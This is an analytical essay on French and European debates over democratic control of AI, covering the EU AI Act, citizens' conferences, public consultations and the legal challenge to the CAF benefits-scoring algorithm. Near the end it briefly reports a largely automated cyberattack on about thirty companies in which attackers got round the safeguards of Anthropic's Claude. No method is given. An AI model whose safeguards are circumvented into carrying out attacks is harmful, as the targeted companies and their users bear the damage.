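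At the summit, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told European leaders that their digital rules stood in the way of AI. Régnauld, in his solo book, thinks this confrontation hid a deeper agreement, because both sides wanted to digitise everything and differed mainly over the rules. Benayoun hasn't made this point herself, but it raises a problem for her argument. If charters are too weak because nobody enforces them, binding law ought to be the remedy.

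### Does binding law ask about need?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives some support to people who defend charters as preparation for law. Its preamble refers to the ethical principles that Metzinger's group drew up in 2019. The Act also bans some forms of social scoring, so one of the red lines that the group had removed is now law, with penalties for violations. The other example is not, because the Act doesn't apply to military systems. European legislators might have banned social scoring without the guidelines, but the guidelines didn't prevent them from doing so.

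Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. As The Next Web (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No ethics committee in France has comparable powers.

In his interview with Gresea, Maxime Fournes of Pause AI supports the Act as a reasonable first step but thinks it is far too weak. He says it mostly sorts systems by their use, although the same model can write poems or help with cyberattacks. It also lets companies keep training ever more powerful models without asking permission. He would require authorisation for training above a certain amount of computing power. His criticism is about danger, so a safe product that nobody needs would also pass his test.

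For a few uses, the Act does let people decide whether to have a technology at all. The bans are one example, and live facial recognition by the police in public places is another. It is lawful only where a country's own legislation allows it, so a parliament can debate the technology and refuse it, which is what Benayoun asks for. Even where it is lawful, the police may use it only for specified purposes, and before each use the authorities must consider how much harm would result from not using it.

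The Act treats most AI systems differently. One of its stated purposes is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and it obliges member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, much as Villani had proposed. It also limits how far a country can restrict systems that comply with the common rules. An advertising company that used a screen to read passers-by's emotions would have to tell them about it, among other duties, but no one would have to show that the screen was needed there.

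Le Mouton numérique told Gresea that the central question is need, which is different from use. The collective asks whether people need AI at all if it means opening new mines and building data centres that may endanger groundwater. It admits that critics can miss such questions too, since its own campaign against the university admissions algorithm paid too little attention to the underlying policy of selecting students.

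The word "need" also causes difficulties. Régnauld notes that the French are among the world's most active users of generative AI, and a defender of AI could fairly say that this use shows what they want. Some use it because an employer expects them to or because a company has added it to software they already had, but many choose it freely. A public body that declared their use unnecessary would have to give a good reason.

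That difficulty is smaller when the state is the user, because it spends public money and people often can't go elsewhere. Under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, a prefecture that used AI to help examine applications for residence permits would have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. Its officials would have to describe how they meant to use the system, whom it might harm and who would supervise it, but they wouldn't have to compare it with hiring more staff.

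## What does she propose instead, and could it work?

The AI Act seldom requires anyone to ask whether an AI system is needed, so the question has to be raised some other way. Benayoun and Régnauld want citizens to raise it. According to Bortzmeyer, they first try to restore people's confidence that a democracy can decide such things. He likes their reminder that France set up its social security system just after the war had ruined the country.

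They then suggest asking whether each new technology will favour democracy or authoritarian tendencies. The American writer Lewis Mumford made a similar distinction in 1964 between "authoritarian" techniques, which depend on large centralised systems, and "democratic" ones, which small groups can run for themselves. Some technologies are easy to place. Bortzmeyer remarks that nobody will run nuclear power stations as small local ventures, and people could have known that before the first one opened. Digital networks are harder to place because the ones that helped #MeToo organise also let companies and the police track people.

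In *To your machines, citizens!*, Deprez explains a different criterion from the philosopher Adeline Barbin, who calls a technique democratic when people can take an active part in deciding which values it will embody or allow. Even a centralised national electricity grid could meet it if the public had a real say in the grid's purpose. No one can judge this from the machine alone, so a lot depends on how citizens take part.

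### Citizens' conferences and paid users

Benayoun and Régnauld's preferred method is the citizens' conference, which Denmark's Board of Technology developed in the 1980s. Organisers often draw the panel by lot, so that it doesn't consist only of people who already care about the subject. According to the sponsors of a bill in the Assemblée nationale, the members should then receive training, hear informed people who disagree with one another, and deliberate. Their recommendations should go to a public and parliamentary debate or to a referendum. The sponsors add that discussing a matter of general interest isn't enough to make a meeting of citizens a citizens' conference.

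Bortzmeyer takes the five real cases at the end of the book as evidence that the future isn't decided in advance, but he doesn't say who took part or what changed as a result. Citizens can deliberate well without influencing the government's decision. The members of the climate convention, for example, unsuccessfully asked the government to wait before selling 5G licences.

In Benayoun and colleagues' discussion at the Fonda, she proposed that users join the groups that think about a technology and be paid for it, because otherwise they couldn't take part. A cleaner who works evenings loses wages by attending a meeting, while a manufacturer's representative attends as part of the job. The climate convention had already paid its members on this principle, at the rate for jurors in criminal trials.

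A service affects more people than its users, and involving users early in its design doesn't guarantee that they can refuse it. During the website's design, applicants for residence permits could have asked for more appointments, but the designers had no power over the prefecture's budget.

Barbin wants citizens to come in earlier still, when governments decide what research to fund. Scientists may find that extreme, but she replies that research already depends on political decisions about funding, so the only question is how democratic those decisions are. She also distrusts consultations whose purpose is to make an innovation acceptable. Her example is the European rule that food companies must label genetically modified ingredients. Shoppers can then avoid those ingredients, but the rule gives nobody an occasion to discuss whether genetically modified crops were a good idea.

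Designing software with citizens is largely untried. Hugues Bersini, who works on AI for public services at the FARI institute in Brussels, told Gresea that he dreamed of democratic control over algorithms and thought the climate convention's method worked rather well. But none of the participatory exercises he knew of had produced an algorithm that citizens wrote together, and his own institute had never managed to organise one.

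### What can citizens know in advance?

One of Bortzmeyer's two objections to this part of the book is that Benayoun and Régnauld neglect the knowledge that participants need. He writes that an election gives the same vote to someone who has studied a question and someone who hasn't watched a single video about it, and that this is especially harmful when the question is technical. He recalls a poll that asked the French public whether chloroquine worked against Covid-19, which he found absurd because nobody knew how much effort the respondents had made to learn about the subject. He doesn't want to leave decisions to professionals, which he calls technocracy, and he finds politicians just as ignorant as other citizens.

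Citizens' conferences answer this objection fairly well, and Bortzmeyer partly concedes this when he says that people drawn by lot have a chance to learn. One such person, Martine D., sat on a commission on AI at the Conseil économique, social et environnemental, an assembly that advises the government. In the Conseil national du numérique's record of the morning before the Paris summit, she says that it is normal to be apprehensive about such a complex subject, but that the hearings taught her a lot. She is only one witness, and the assembly helped organise the event where she spoke. Also, only the panel learns, so other voters may reject conclusions that they would have reached themselves after several weekends of hearings.

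The other objection is that the effects of a technology often surprise even the people who made it, and keep changing. Bortzmeyer doubts that a debate held before the internet spread would have predicted what happened, since nothing in the network of the 1980s foreshadowed today's Facebook. Training can't solve this, because the experts can't predict the effects either. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, changing it has become slow and expensive.

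A panel can still ask about what is known at the start, such as who will own the system, who can switch it off and what it would cost to remove. It can also recommend a trial with a fixed end date, but it can't check the results once it has disbanded.

A permanent assembly drawn by lot, with real powers, would do better here, because it could return to a technology once the effects began to show and wouldn't have to wait for a minister to invite it. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had something close to this since 2019. A permanent council of citizens chooses subjects for panels drawn by lot and follows up on their recommendations. The regional parliament has to respond to the recommendations but can reject them, so even this model leaves the decision with parliament.

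### The consultations of 2025 and 2026

Recent French consultations on AI have mostly used a cheaper method, in which anyone can answer online. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, the participation platform Make.org ran one with partners that included the Conseil national du numérique and the École normale supérieure. More than 11,000 people took part. Axel Dauchez, who heads Make.org, said citizens and experts agreed more than he would have expected. Most were open to AI in public services, even for medical diagnosis, but they wanted it to help humans decide, not decide for them. They also didn't want the state to use it only to streamline services.

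When Dauchez and his colleague from the École normale supérieure presented these results, they did not name any decision that the consultation had changed. Macron announced his data centre plan only days later, so investors had almost certainly begun negotiating it before the presentation.

Paris held a longer consultation on AI. The city heard from more than 50 experts between March and September 2024, consulted residents that autumn and held a public day for over 700 people in January 2025. The two priorities that emerged were training and a system of oversight in which civil society would help monitor AI projects that the city had assessed beforehand. This system could give residents real influence over future projects, but the city had begun several AI experiments before it consulted them.

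The next national consultation ran from 9 December 2025 to 12 January 2026 on Agora, the government's participation platform. The new advisory council on AI and digital technology asked the public what it should work on. The Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique's *Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique* (2026) records that 6,122 people answered. Managers and professionals made up 45% of them and manual workers 0.4%, or about two dozen people, though 22% gave no occupation. Manual workers are nearly a fifth of people in work in France.

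This matters for the results, because senior managers were 15 points more likely than other groups to feel enthusiastic. Even so, 31% of participants called digital technology and AI the main threat to democracy, and another 53% called them a threat but thought others were greater. Only 3% wanted companies to regulate themselves.

The form also limited what people could say. Asked what the state should do above all, participants could choose answers such as training the public, supporting French and European companies or punishing those that break the rules. They could not choose to limit the technology or do without some of it. People who wanted that had to write it under "other", and about a quarter of the 602 who used that box asked for strict limits. Some wanted a moratorium on generative AI.

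The council promised to base its 2026 opinions on the answers, which is more than the organisers of many consultations offer. Participants were therefore helping to set its agenda, but the council only advises the government, and ministers can ignore it.

Online consultations thus lack the two features that make citizens' conferences attractive, since they don't select participants by lot or teach them anything. Some critics doubt participation schemes of every kind. Speakers in an interview with CaMBo (2025), a magazine about the Bordeaux area, argue that such schemes, including citizens' conventions, don't resolve the crisis of democracy and tend to make it worse by adding to unequal representation and distrust of institutions. Drawing lots and paying participants should reduce the inequality, but distrust may well grow if a government asks for recommendations and then drops them.

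### The campaign against the benefits algorithm

Le Mouton numérique also went to court in October 2024, when it and 14 other organisations challenged the algorithm that France's family benefits offices, the CAF, use to choose whom to check for errors and fraud. They brought the case before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, on grounds of data protection and discrimination. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net reports in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that the software analyses data on more than 32 million people every month and calculates over 13 million scores. Having a low income, being unemployed or receiving disability benefits raises a person's score and therefore their chance of being checked.

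By January 2026 the coalition had grown to 25 organisations, including a large trade union and groups of affected people. The Défenseur des droits, France's ombudsman, had told the court that the algorithm discriminated. The coalition had also obtained an internal 2025 study that acknowledged discriminatory effects.

Cnaf, the national fund that runs the system, published the source code of its current algorithm on 15 January. *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (Cnaf, 2026) presents the new model as more transparent and describes the fund's ethics committee and charter. The committee considered harder questions than critics of ethics bodies might expect. According to minutes published by Cnaf (2025), a working group heard that a debate about choosing people at random would be hard to avoid, and that a court might treat a decision as automated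 if the score had determined it, even with an official involved.

Some deputies in the Assemblée nationale proposed an amendment that would have made checks random unless specific information pointed to fraud, and would have ruled out any use of income or family situation. This would end the discrimination that the coalition complains of, but people would still face the same checks.

Le Mouton numérique came to see this as the weak point of its own campaign. In early 2026 it told Gresea that journalists had written many articles about the algorithm, but that it was hard to find accounts from people whose benefits had been frozen for long periods during a check. In its view, the checks serve less to detect fraud than to discourage people from claiming what they are owed, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether a program, an official or chance picks the names. The collective feared that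 if the court abolished the algorithm, human agents alone would decide on checks that were just as numerous and unjust, but the public would lose interest in the people who faced them.

Humans already start many checks. Cnaf (2026) says its offices also open cases when staff notice an inconsistency or an outside body reports someone. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), the police request several thousand checks a year and don't have to give any reason beyond suspicion. The group documented cases where the CAF checked "yellow vest" protesters at police request after their arrest at a demonstration. It is also suing over these arrangements, so it isn't a neutral source, but its account shows that a check can be unjust even when no score triggered it.

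The collective's claim about the purpose of the checks is harder to establish. Cnaf says it detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, so the checks find some, though this figure doesn't measure how many people they frighten away. The collective also goes too far in saying that the method of selection doesn't matter. Random checks would reach more families who are comfortable enough to complain effectively, and politicians might then soften the checks sooner.

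### A middle-class criticism?

The collective called technocritique a largely "bourgeois" discipline in the countries of the North and counted its own members among the privileged. It said that such critics seldom worry about being shut out of university or losing benefits. They start from what they know, such as statistical models, computer security and European regulations. They therefore notice social harm mainly when a technology they already study causes it, and may miss worse harm elsewhere. The collective asked whether critics of technology should stop launching their own campaigns and support those that affected people have already begun.

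This was a collective statement, and Benayoun has not adopted it as her own position. It is still relevant to her proposals, because a panel asked about a benefits algorithm will probably recommend a fairer algorithm, while people who have been through a benefits check might want to discuss why the state treats claimants as suspects. Paying users would help them take part, but they would also need a say in what the panel is asked.

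The collective valued the benefits campaign partly because it made the dangers of AI more tangible than science fiction's distant dystopias do. But some dangers outside the benefits office have also become real. Maxime Fournes of Pause AI, whom Gresea interviewed for the same issue, cites a largely automated cyberattack on about thirty companies, in which the attackers got round the safeguards of Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic.

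Fournes expects the risks to grow as models become more powerful. He wants to halt the race to artificial general intelligence while existing systems stay in use and research turns to specialised ones. Citizens' conventions, public consultations and parliamentary debates would take place during the pause. Work on general AI could resume only after researchers had shown they could make it pursue the goals people give it, and after society had decided who would control it. His proposal is one answer to Bortzmeyer's point about foresight, because it has people wait when they can't predict the effects and may not be able to undo them.

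Le Mouton numérique objects to opposing AI as a whole, a position it finds comfortable but of little practical use. It points out that workers in poorer countries who label data for AI companies are demanding better pay and bargaining power, and that a blanket refusal ignores them. Fournes doesn't propose a blanket refusal, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to him. In his solo book of 2026, Régnauld criticises people whose position is closer to Fournes's, because they treat a halt or a moratorium as the only solution and don't challenge the capitalist order that finances AI.

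Régnauld's own aim is "technical democracy", or democratic control over the design of technology. Society would cut back technology where it needs to and decide the purposes of the rest through open debate. He looks to trade unions, public services and local authorities to organise much of this, and wants some digital infrastructure under collective ownership. He also proposes a right not to digitise an activity, or to reverse its digitisation. French law already contains a small part of that right. In 2022 the Conseil d'État ruled that the government could require online applications for residence permits only if it offered another way to people who couldn't manage them, though prefectures still have to find staff to provide it.
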